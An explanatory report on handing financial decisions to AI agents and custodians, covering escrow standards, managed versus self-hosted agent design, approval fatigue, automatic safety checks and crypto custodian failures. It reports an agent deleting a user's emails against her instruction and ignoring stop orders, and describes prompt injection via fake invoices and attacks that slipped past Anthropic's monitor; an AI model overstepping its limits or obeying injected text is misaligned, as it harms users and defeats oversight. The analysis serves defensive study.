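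The draft standard *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) shows how such a program could work. Each job has a client, a provider who does the work, and an evaluator who judges it. The client creates the job, names the evaluator and sets an expiry time, then deposits the price once the parties have agreed on it. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, such as its fingerprint. The evaluator then either approves the work, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does neither before the job expires, the client gets a refund.

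After the deposit, the client can't take the money back on its own, which protects a provider who has started work. The standard has no way to appeal the evaluator's decision. The client may act as its own evaluator, but then the provider has to trust the client to approve good work.

The sample code gives an administrator and the provider more power than this description suggests. Even while a job is under way, the administrator can replace the program's rules and raise the combined fees to 100%. The next approval could then send the whole payment to the platform. The written standard also requires the client to state the price it expects when it deposits, but the sample code leaves out that check. A provider could therefore raise the price just before the deposit goes through, up to the amount the client has authorised the program to take.

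In *TessPay* (2026), the money stays in escrow while the agent works and produces cryptographic evidence that it did the task. The Commerce Payments Protocol, which Coinbase and Shopify introduced in 2025, lets the buyer reclaim a held payment when the hold expires. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) points out that the business also holds something for the buyer, such as a hotel room or stock. If the two holds end at different times, the buyer's money may stay locked after the room has gone to someone else, or the room may stay empty after the buyer has her money back.

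Escrow for agents can also concentrate risk. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that every job on the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace for AI agents, settles through a single escrow contract. A flaw in that contract could affect every open job at once.

### Who judges the work when both parties are programs?

*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) argues that existing payment protocols for agents all assume somebody has already judged the work, and that none of them evaluates it.

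When a computer can check the work exactly, the main question is who may start the check. In *SoK*, a 2026 survey of systems for trade between agents, Sun, Xiong and colleagues ran ERC-8183's escrow with documents whose correct fingerprint was known in advance. They built cases in which the evaluator misbehaved or stayed silent:

| Evaluator | Bad work paid | Good work paid |
|---|---|---|
| Free to decide | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
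| Bound to an automatic check | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| Automatic check that the provider can start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

These cases were constructed, so the numbers aren't error rates to expect in practice. The automatic check stopped payments for bad work, but an evaluator could still deny payment for good work by never running the check. That problem disappeared once the provider could run it.

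Most work that people care about has no such fingerprint. In *ERC-8183*, an online discussion of the standard, a developer described an evaluator that has three AI models review each piece of work. In one test, two models approved the work and one didn't, and the evaluator refused payment. If the models' votes count equally, all three must approve before payment is made.

Suppose each of three models is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Requiring all three to approve the work would let through 0.1% of bad work but reject about 27% of good work. A provider who spends 80 on each job and charges 100 would lose an average of about 7 per honest job. With a majority vote, both error rates would be about 2.8%, well within the limit. But Sun and colleagues warn that models may share sources, prompts and tools, and so make the same mistakes.

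An evaluator can also be dishonest. In the sample code, it earns its fee only when it approves, which rewards leniency. Participants in the *ERC-8183* discussion talked about making evaluators post a stake and assigning them at random, so that clients can't pick a friendly one. One noted that the stake must be worth more than an evaluator could gain by cheating. World Chain, a network that verifies whether its users are human, adopted the standard in March 2026 and lets a job require a human evaluator, according to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*. A person may judge a table design better than three models, but would be too slow and expensive for a job worth ten cents.

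In *ERC-8183*, another participant asked why a satisfied client can't release the money itself. Letting it do so would be faster and would leave the evaluator with only the disputed jobs, as in a three-key arrangement.

### When nobody can undo a commitment

Better tools for making commitments also help people who make threats. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI systems' ability to commit could backfire by "preventing recourse in high-stakes scenarios and enabling extortion and brinkmanship". One of their examples is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Victims are more likely to pay if the hacker can guarantee that the files will be restored. An escrow program that released the payment only for a working decryption key would give victims the same assurance it gives honest buyers.

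Under the dual-deposit contract, commitment can enable extortion. Suppose a buyer threatens to withhold confirmation unless the seller pays her 60. With deposits of 50, carrying out the threat would cost her 50 and gain her nothing, so the seller can ignore it. But if she hands the decision to an agent whose code provably never confirms without the payment, the seller must either pay 60 or lose 150.

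Even well-meant commitments can be mistaken. Hammond and colleagues note that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to remove themselves from decisions. They recommend keeping humans involved when the stakes are high and designing agents that can renegotiate when circumstances change.

Escrow can allow some renegotiation and still protect the seller. In a three-key arrangement, Ines and the seller can cancel the trade at any time if both sign, but she can't cancel without him. ERC-8183 has no such option after the deposit. If Ines's agent misreads her instructions and orders the wrong work, then unless the evaluator rejects the job, her money stays locked until the job expires, even if she notices within a minute and the provider is happy to cancel.

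## AI agents run by a provider

Ines would rather catch such a mistake before her money leaves the account. Even a short instruction like "pay this invoice" passes through several parts of the agent, so whether she can catch it in time depends on where the agent runs and who controls each part.

### One invoice, two agents

Suppose Ines uses a bookkeeping app to pay her timber merchant. The app's maker is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts an AI system to use. It has built the app on a managed service from a *provider*, the company that supplies the AI system. On Anthropic's service, the payment would go roughly like this:

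1. The app sends Ines's message and the invoice to a session on Anthropic's servers. The deployer has already chosen the session's model, instructions and tools.
2. The harness passes all of this to the model. The model can't pay anyone itself, so it produces a request to use the bank's payment tool, with a payee and an amount.
3. The service checks the request against the deployer's permission rules, then runs it, refuses it or waits for approval.
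4. A separate program fetches the bank login from the vault and sends the request to the bank.
5. The bank makes its own checks and pays or refuses.
6. The harness records each step in a log and passes the result back to the model, which reports to Ines or asks for another tool.

According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness never receives the login. Anthropic explains that requests to outside services through a connector wait for approval by default, but the deployer can turn off the approval requirement.

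OpenAI's *Agents API* describes a similar division of work. OpenAI runs the sessions and recovers them after a failure, while the deployer supplies the tools and chooses where the agent's code runs. The deployer can also keep step 4 by writing the payment as a function in its own program. OpenAI explains that the session then waits until the deployer's program has run the function and returned the result. OpenAI's servers can therefore request a payment but can't make one. Anthropic offers the same option under the name "custom tools".

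With a self-hosted agent, the steps are the same, but usually everything except the model runs on Ines's computer. The program checks the model's request against a settings file, uses a login stored on the machine, and writes the log to her disk.

| Part | Managed agent | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The deployer chooses it; the provider can withdraw it | Ines chooses it; its provider can withdraw it, unless she runs it herself |
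| Harness | The provider can change it; the deployer can interrupt it | Ines can change it or close it |
| Login | The deployer can delete it; the bank can cancel it | Ines can delete it; the bank can cancel it |
| Permission rules | The deployer sets them, and can give the provider a veto | Ines sets them, or her employer does |
| Payment | Only the bank can halt or reverse it | Only the bank can halt or reverse it |
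| Log | The provider stores it; the deployer can read or delete it | Ines can read, alter or delete it |

Ines hardly appears in the middle column. She can halt the agent only if the app has a stop button, and she can read the log only if the app displays it. According to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, only developers and administrators can open the company's own viewer for these logs. A business that uses the service directly is its own deployer, so it holds those powers.

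Running an agent on one's own machine doesn't guarantee control of it either. According to Anthropic, an organisation can send permission settings to every copy of Claude Code its employees use, and a running session fetches them within an hour.

### What the provider's machinery prevents

Anthropic's managed service originally kept the log, the harness and the agent's working files in one *container*, a sealed-off part of a server. If the container failed, the whole session was lost. The container also held the logins, so a *prompt injection*, a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads, could reach them just by getting the model to search its own container.

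Anthropic then separated the parts. The agent's code now runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that contains no usable logins, and the log is stored outside both the sandbox and the harness. If the sandbox fails, the model receives an error message and can request a new sandbox. If the harness crashes, a new harness reads the log and continues from the last entry.

Payments need one more protection. If the harness crashes after the bank has paid but before logging the payment, the new harness may pay again. Payment systems commonly prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank can ignore a repeat.

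In Anthropic's vault, the deployer can also list the outside services that may receive a particular secret. If a fake invoice tricks the agent into sending the bank login to a thief's website, the thief gets only a placeholder. But some services exchange a stored secret for a temporary pass, and that pass enters the sandbox without a placeholder to hide it.

Ines could build much of this at home with a separate computer and a program that adds her logins to requests as they leave that computer, but few people would. By default, a program on her laptop can usually open the same files she can, including her tax returns and saved passwords, while a managed agent can access only what someone gives it.

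Some arrangements split control between the provider and the customer. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes self-hosted sandboxes, which keep the agent's code and files on the customer's machines while Anthropic runs the harness. The customer can halt anything running in the sandbox by switching off a computer, without Anthropic's cooperation. OpenAI also lets customers rent a sandbox from a company such as Cloudflare or Modal, which can then halt the work too.

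### What others can change

The deployer writes the agent's standing instructions, which Ines may never see. The deployer might instruct the agent to prefer a payment method that earns the deployer a fee, which raises the question of what loyalty an intermediary owes her. On Anthropic's service these instructions are fixed for the life of a session, but Anthropic's *Session operations* describes how a deployer can add more while the session is open, if the model supports it.

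Both services give some protection against a sudden change of model. Anthropic doesn't allow the model to change during a session. OpenAI copies the deployer's settings when a session begins, and according to OpenAI, a later change of model affects only new turns, not the work in progress. But the harness can change without the deployer doing anything. Anthropic once found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish tasks as it neared the limit of how much text it could handle, so engineers changed the harness to clear that text periodically. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the fix became useless. It is convenient to have a provider maintain the harness, but it also means that an agent Ines tested in May may behave differently in June, even though neither she nor the deployer has changed it.

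A provider can suspend an account too. If it suspends the deployer's account, every customer of the bookkeeping app loses the agent on the same day, including those who did nothing wrong and have no contract with the provider. The provider can also stop offering the model, as happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Servers fail even when there is no dispute. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. Most of those hours don't matter for invoices. The danger is a partial failure in which the agent keeps working but the provider's servers don't accept an order to stop.

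A self-hosted agent that relies on a remote model also stops working when that model is unavailable. But Ines still has her files, logins and log, and she can connect the agent to a different model.

### Do people read what they approve?

If Ines can't inspect every part of the system, she could still insist on approving every action, but the evidence suggests she would soon stop using this veto properly.

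Claude Code long asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users review carelessly, because if only 2% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they object when a decision is worth thinking about. Many have stopped looking at individual commands. At some point, 62% of users have either turned off the requests entirely or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all requests turned off.

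Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request on the tester's screen with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, a separate program that reviews the agent's requests, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

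Requiring both the check and the testers to approve each command would have added very little to the check alone. The check blocked 937 commands, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only 6 that the check allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands and still let 110 through.

Anthropic had a stake in this result, since it was about to make the automatic check the default. The testers were working on someone else's project with nothing of their own at risk, and Ines might pay more attention to her own bank account than they did to the project. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and a single changed digit in a merchant's account number would be much harder to notice.

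Data from real use also favor the automatic check, though this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work, and an AI model graded the sessions.

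### From approving to interrupting

People who stop approving each step may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by a user's 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

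Users give up approving actions in exchange for being able to stop them. That works well for software, where a user can test the result and go back to an earlier version. Nearly all of these data come from software work. It works less well for payments, because a bank transfer can finish in one second, while the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Not every interruption prevented an error. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

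Someone also has to be there to watch. Anthropic's managed service can start agents on a schedule, so Ines's invoices could go out at three in the morning, when nobody is awake to interrupt the agent.

### How an automatic check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of the check. Safe actions, such as reading a file, skip it. Actions that could do real harm go to a model that gets the user's messages and the agent's requests. It doesn't get the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. It doesn't get web pages or files either, which keeps malicious text in them from reaching it. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage checks again what the first one blocked.

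If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to stop and ask the user.

Anthropic tested the early version on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Sample | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real cases where the agent went too far | 52 | 17% wrongly allowed |
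| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% wrongly allowed |

The middle row matters most, but its sample is small. Nine misses out of 52 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A programmer who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to erase its history. Similarly, a user who writes "pay this invoice" hasn't agreed to send the money to a new account number that arrived in a later email.

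A deployer can also weaken the check by accident. In Anthropic's managed service, whatever the app sends as a user's message counts as what the user wants, but text the agent finds on a web page doesn't. If the bookkeeping app pastes invoices into Ines's messages, an instruction hidden in a fake one counts as hers.

Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment got past the check, and he worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test such attacks, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with the check turned on. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged only 0.09% even without the check. The test therefore provides little evidence about what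 the check adds, though it is good evidence that these models resist these particular attacks. In a separate pilot, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check directly. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

### Two hundred actions a day

Suppose Ines's agent takes 200 actions a day, and 2 of them would be harmful. A tired user catches 10% of harmful actions and never blocks a good one. An automatic check catches 80% but blocks 1% of the 198 good actions.

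| | Harmful actions that get through | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 2 | 0 |
| Tired user | 1.8 | 0 |
| Automatic check | 0.4 | About 2 |

The check prevents 1.4 more harmful actions than the user does, but blocks about 2 good ones. It is the better choice if a harmful action does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a good one. That is nearly always true, since a blocked agent usually just tries another way.

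The check is better than a tired user, but it may not be good enough. It lets through 0.4 harmful actions a day, or about 100 in a working year of 250 days. If each is a misfiled receipt that takes five minutes to correct, Ines loses about one working day a year. If each sends $2,000 to a fraudster and she can't get it back, she loses $200,000. She needs an additional safeguard for irreversible actions.

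Ines could review only the irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's systems, about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, her agent would take one or two irreversible actions a day. A bookkeeping agent probably takes more, but she would have time to read even ten a day.

Suppose one of the two harmful actions each day is irreversible, the check catches 80% of those, and Ines catches 80% of the rest. Then 0.04 irreversible mistakes a day get through, or 10 a year instead of 50. But this assumes that Ines spots the check's misses as reliably as she spots other mistakes. Anthropic's testers did not. They refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. If Ines catches only half of what the check misses, 25 irreversible mistakes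 a year get through.

Fewer requests won't be enough, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even before they got tired. A request should also point out what is unusual, such as a merchant's new account number. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

Another approach, which doesn't depend on anyone reading a request carefully, is to make fewer actions irreversible. A bank that holds payments to new accounts for a day gives Ines time to notice a mistake, and an agent wallet with a small balance caps what she can lose.

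### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent she was running on a Mac mini. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox and, according to Tom's Hardware, added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails from the real inbox, although Goldman (2026) reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

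Yue's screenshots, described by Krebs on Security (2026), show her ordering the agent by instant message to stop. It carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She called the incident a "rookie mistake".

Accounts of the damage differ. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails, Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

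Yue's explanation, given in the same database entry, is that the agent lost her instruction during *compaction*. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness replaces older messages with a summary when a task gets long. The summary apparently left out her instruction to wait. Nothing else in the system enforced that instruction or her orders to stop, so both worked only if the model read and followed them.

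A managed service could have enforced both the pause before deletions and the interrupt. If Yue had connected her mail through one of Anthropic's connectors and kept the default setting, the service would have paused before each deletion, whatever was in the model's context. Interrupts also go to the service rather than the model, so she could have sent one from her phone if the app had a button for it. The log would have shown what the agent had deleted.

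A self-hosted agent can have enforced rules too. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on a user's own machine, requires confirmation before using any tool the user has marked for it. The rule is in a settings file, so compaction can't remove it. A rule like this, stored outside the model's context, would have protected Yue's inbox without a managed service. But if she had been asked to approve hundreds of deletions one at a time, she might have approved them without reading or turned the requests off. A single list of everything the agent proposed to delete would have been easier to check.

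In other ways she would have been worse off. A managed agent wouldn't have been running on her Mac mini, so she would have needed the provider's servers to accept her order to stop it. On Anthropic's service, an interrupt normally reaches every thread of a session, according to Anthropic. However, it doesn't end a *workflow run*, which is work the agent has started in separate threads. To end one, the customer has to wait for it to finish or send the agent a message asking it to stop, which is what failed for Yue. She also couldn't have deleted the session while it was still running, and its record, which could include the text of her emails, would have stayed on Anthropic's servers until she deleted it.

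With either kind of agent, she might have been able to cut off its access at the source, through her email account's security settings.

### What companies disclose about stopping and testing

Before choosing an agent, Ines might want to know whether it has a working stop button and whether anyone has tested its safety. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for this kind of information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025.

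They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) had no documented stop option even though they run autonomously. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all its agents at once or take an agent out of service entirely, so stopping one error interrupts other work. If Ines had to halt her payroll to stop one wrong payment, she might hesitate too long.

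Information about testing was scarcer. Staufer and colleagues found no disclosed results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. In cases like Yue's, a test of the model alone wouldn't reveal that the harness can drop an instruction.

The index covers only public information, so a company may have built a feature or run a test that the index doesn't list. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies replied with substantive comments. The researchers also didn't test the agents, so a documented stop button may not work when someone needs it.

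Most of the 30 agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, with other companies' software built on top. A fault in one of those models could therefore cause correlated failures among customers who chose different products. The layers also make it hard to say who is at fault. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* concludes that "no single entity bears clear responsibility" for how these agents behave. If Ines's agent pays the wrong account, the deployer can blame the model, the provider can blame the deployer's instructions, and the bank can say that the login was valid.

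## The accountability that must replace direct control

Once Ines gives up some of the four powers, other people must be obliged to do for her what she used to do for herself, even if they make fewer mistakes than she did.

### Why fewer errors are not enough

Suppose Ines wants to send $5,000 to a friend's new business, and her custodian refuses because its software rates the business a likely fraud. A month later the business collapses, and Ines admits she would have lost the money. The refusal was a success in terms of reliability, but she may still resent it because it was her money and her friend.

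This is paternalism if the custodian acted for her sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: someone interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because they believe it will benefit her. A custodian that delays payments to earn interest on them is disloyal rather than paternalistic, because it isn't acting for her benefit.

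Some paternalism is easy to accept. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge who can't understand a shouted warning. A *soft* paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, while a *hard* paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. A custodian that delays the $5,000, explains its concern to Ines and then follows her decision practices soft paternalism. Similarly, an agent might correct Ines's means, by finding the same screws at half the price, or her ends, by dropping her loyal timber dealer because loyalty is inefficient.

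People who reject paternalism often say that it does more harm than good, which measurement can partly test. But if making her own decisions is part of what makes Ines's life go well, every override does some harm, even when it saves her money. The models of when an agent should ask left out this harm. In the oak example, it would count in favour of asking.

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, makes an objection that applies even if the custodian never interferes. He holds that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates this with a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, this slave would be fairly free, and would become freer as he learned to keep his master in a good mood. Pettit's followers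 find that absurd, because the master can still do as he likes. They call such uncontrolled power *domination*.

A customer is far better off than a slave, but part of the argument still applies. Ines may learn which payments trigger her custodian's fraud checks and split up those payments to avoid a freeze. Her account would then be frozen less often, but the custodian would have as much power over it as before.

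Critics such as Robert Goodin and Ian Carter reply that domination is just an obscure name for the risk of interference. They see little to complain about if the chance of a wrongful freeze is one in a million. Pettit answers that it matters how the risk became so low, because making a master kinder does not make him less of a master. This matters in practice for Ines, because a rule that someone can enforce against the company still protects her after its managers change.

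### Consent, contest and exit

Pettit accepts some of the powers that one person holds over another. In one of his examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her, but he answers to her for how he uses the key, so he doesn't dominate her. A wallet that delays withdrawals because its owner requested the delay works the same way.

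Philosophers disagree about what keeps a power like Bob's from being arbitrary. Some say it must be controlled by effective rules that everyone concerned knows. Others say the people subject to it must control it, directly or indirectly. A custodian that freezes accounts under published rules enforced by a regulator could meet the first condition, but it would not meet the second unless customers had some say in the rules. Pettit's proposals for governments combine the two. Officials must give reasons that the public can debate, and everyone must be able to object and have their objections heard in an impartial forum.

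Companies usually rely instead on Ines's consent to their terms. But Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* points out that a signed contract doesn't guarantee freedom if one party can rewrite the terms alone. Her consent also means little if she had no better choice, or if an approval she gave in May covers a use nobody had thought of until June.

The ability to leave might make up for that. If Ines can easily move to a competitor, a company that treats her badly loses her business, and Pettit himself regards exchange in a competitive market as largely free of domination. This argument works best for everyday annoyances, such as high fees, and badly in an emergency, because a custodian that freezes an account also stops the customer from leaving. Even where one customer could leave, thousands trying to do so on the same day may not be able to.

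Leaving also achieves little if every provider is alike. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, discusses workers who can quit any particular job but have to sell their labour to some employer. He argues that even reasonable alternatives don't always end this dependence, because workers may still need other people's cooperation or permission to produce anything. Ines is a customer, not a worker, and she can live without cryptocurrency. But if every custodian used the same fraud-scoring company, that company's mistake would affect her at all of them. Similarly, an agent from a new provider may run on the model she was trying to leave.

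Self-custody is therefore valuable even to people who never choose it. As long as Ines can take her coins and hold the key herself, custodians can't force terms on her by agreeing among themselves. AI agents need an equivalent, but Chan and colleagues think it may not appear by itself, because a dominant developer could gain by making its identity or reputation system incompatible with its rivals'. Restaurants already face a similar problem, since they can't move their Yelp profiles to Google. If Ines switches developers, she may lose the good record her agent spent two years building with her suppliers.

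### A duty for each lost power

Since consent and exit each fail in some cases, an intermediary should also owe Ines something specific for each power it takes from her:

| Power she gives up | What the intermediary owes her | How she could check |
|---|---|---|
| To act | Loyalty and care | It names every commission or partner that could affect its choices |
| To approve | Notice and reasons | When it refuses or makes a payment, it tells her which rule applied and why |
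| To stop | A response deadline | She sends a test order to stop and times the response |
| To withdraw | Segregated assets and a tested exit | She withdraws a small sum to her own key, and exports her agent's records |

Loyalty and care are both necessary, because a company could be honest but lose the customer's coins, or be skilful but steal them. If the company tells her when it blocks a payment and why, she can distinguish a false alarm from a rule she should object to. The company can fairly reply that a detailed explanation would teach thieves how to avoid its checks, and that laws against money laundering sometimes forbid it to give its reasons. It can still give them in full to an independent reviewer.

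A deadline matters because a promise to respond "promptly" can't be tested. A faulty agent that makes a $50 purchase every minute will spend at most $250 more if the company halts it within five minutes of being ordered to, but $72,000 more if the company takes a day.

A company keeps *segregated* assets apart from its own, in its records and in law, so that its creditors can't claim them if it fails. The exit needs to be tested with many customers withdrawing at once as well as with one, because a company can pay a single withdrawal with money it owes to someone else.

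Four further requirements make these duties enforceable. Records have to show who ordered each action and what belongs to whom. Outside auditors have to compare those records with the actual assets and with everything the company owes, because a list of coins alone can't show that the company is solvent. Compensation has to restore what the customer lost. Appeals have to go to someone other than the person or program that made the decision.

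### Four companies that failed

The terms of service of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, said that customers kept title to their coins, but FTX passed their deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. According to Fortune (2024), the money covered disastrous trades and paid for property and investments in start-ups. Good Morning America reports that prosecutors put the misappropriated customer money at more than $8 billion. FTX looked like Pettit's kind master, and many customers noticed nothing wrong, until they rushed to withdraw in November 2022 and FTX stopped paying.

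Prager Metis had audited the exchange's 2021 accounts, but the audit didn't protect customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, later charged the firm over that work, and the firm settled. Bankman-Fried testified that he hadn't known until the autumn of 2022 that Alameda had spent customers' deposits. The judge found that this testimony was perjury, according to White, who writes a newsletter about the industry. The court also ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years for His Orchestration of Multiple Fraudulent Schemes*.

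The bankruptcy plan that a Delaware court approved in October 2024 promised most customers about 119% of their claims, but it valued each claim at prices from the day of the bankruptcy filing, when a bitcoin was worth about $16,900. A customer who had deposited one bitcoin would get about $20,000, enough to buy about a third of a bitcoin when the court approved the plan, since the price had risen to over $60,000. One victim, Sunil Kavuri, told the sentencing court that it was a "continuous lie" that customers were all made whole.

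FTX broke its promise about who owned the coins, but Celsius, which paid interest on cryptocurrency, had made no such promise to most of its customers. The terms of its Earn accounts gave the company "all right and title" to the coins, including the right to lend or sell them. In January 2023 Martin Glenn, a bankruptcy judge in New York, ruled that customers had formed a valid contract by clicking to accept those terms. The coins in about 600,000 accounts, which had held roughly $4.2 billion in July 2022, therefore belonged to the bankrupt company. The customers became unsecured creditors, who are paid only after creditors with a stronger claim. By August 2025 they had received about 65% of what their coins had been worth at the time of the bankruptcy.

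Celsius also offered a newer service, Custody, whose terms let customers keep title to their coins. The court let some of those customers withdraw their coins during the bankruptcy. Two users of the same app could therefore fare very differently because of a clause that few customers read.

Prime Trust, a custodian in Nevada, failed to safeguard its customers' assets and then failed to tell them. According to its bankruptcy filings, it discovered in December 2021 that it couldn't get into an old wallet that held customers' ether. Over the next few months it spent about $76 million from accounts that held customers' money to buy ether for people who wanted to withdraw. Those customers received their ether, so withdrawals seemed to work. In June 2023 Nevada's financial regulator asked a court to put the company into receivership, reporting that it owed customers about $85 million in cash and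 had about $3 million. If the company had admitted the mistake in 2021, the loss would have been limited to the ether in the old wallet, and customers could have decided whether to stay.

People can lose access to their money even when much of it still exists, as happened with Synapse. The company connected financial apps to banks and kept records of each app user's share of the pooled money. After it filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, about 100,000 people lost access to some $265 million. Jelena McWilliams, the court-appointed trustee, found that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than they owed according to the records. The companies' records disagreed, so nobody could simply pay each person their balance. Federal deposit insurance didn't cover the gap because it pays when a bank fails, and no bank had failed.

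### What custody law now requires

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) addresses several of these failures. It bars custodians from using clients' coins for their own account. Article 75 requires a custodian to keep a register of each client's holdings, send a statement at least every three months, and hold clients' coins apart from its own so that its creditors can't claim them. The custodian must also have procedures to return the coins "as soon as possible", but the article sets no specific deadline.

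Article 75 makes a custodian liable to its client if coins or the keys to them are lost in an incident attributable to the custodian, up to the coins' market value at the time of the loss. The custodian isn't liable if it shows that the incident happened independently of its services and operations, for instance because of a fault in a ledger it doesn't control. It would find that hard to show for a theft through hacked employees, like the one at Binance.

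The limit can still leave part of a client's loss uncompensated. If Ines's bitcoin is worth $60,000 when thieves take it and $80,000 when the custodian pays her, she can buy back only three quarters of it. The article also doesn't compensate her for being unable to pay rent in the meantime, though national law might.

American protection depends more on what kind of company holds the coins and what its contract says. In guidance in place since January 2023, New York's financial regulator tells the custodians it licenses to keep customers' coins separate and not to use them as their own. An SEC rule requires investment advisers to keep clients' funds and securities with a qualified custodian, but it doesn't help someone like Ines, who opens an account herself. State commercial law allows a contract to treat the coins as "financial assets", which generally keeps them from the custodian's creditors.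 The GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect no later than January 2027, will require custodians of dollar-backed tokens to treat them as the customer's property.

These rules mostly determine who owns the coins in a bankruptcy. Unlike MiCA, they don't set a general limit on what a custodian must repay after a theft, so the contract and state law usually determine who bears that loss. Federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at a failed bank, and a separate scheme covers up to $500,000 per customer in cash and securities at a failed broker. Neither covers bitcoin stolen from an exchange.

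### Who has a reason to prevent the loss?

A duty to compensate also affects how careful an intermediary is. Suppose a custodian faces a 1% chance each year of a $500 million theft. For $2 million a year, it can buy a safer signing system that cuts the chance to 0.4%. The expected annual loss falls from $5 million to $2 million. The $3 million saving exceeds the system's cost, so the system is worth buying for everyone taken together.

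The custodian buys the system only if its own share of the $3 million saving exceeds the $2 million cost, so it must bear more than two thirds of any loss. If it bears half, it saves $1.5 million and does better by leaving its customers exposed.

Insolvency can push the company's share of the loss below two thirds even if the law makes it fully liable. If the company is worth $100 million, it can lose only that much in a $500 million theft, and its customers lose the rest. The safer system then saves the company's owners 0.6% of $100 million, or $600,000 a year, but costs $2 million. It pays for itself only if they have more than about $333 million at stake. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after Steven Shavell's 1986 analysis. The $11 billion forfeiture order against Bankman-Fried is an extreme example, since nobody could expect him to pay it.

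A liability cap in the contract has the same effect on a company with plenty of money. If the terms limit all claims to the past year's fees, and those were $10 million, the safer system saves the company only $60,000. The company may still buy the system if a theft would drive away customers, because it would lose future profits too. That is probably one reason Binance repaid its users. But a company close to failing has few future profits to protect and may prefer to take the risk.

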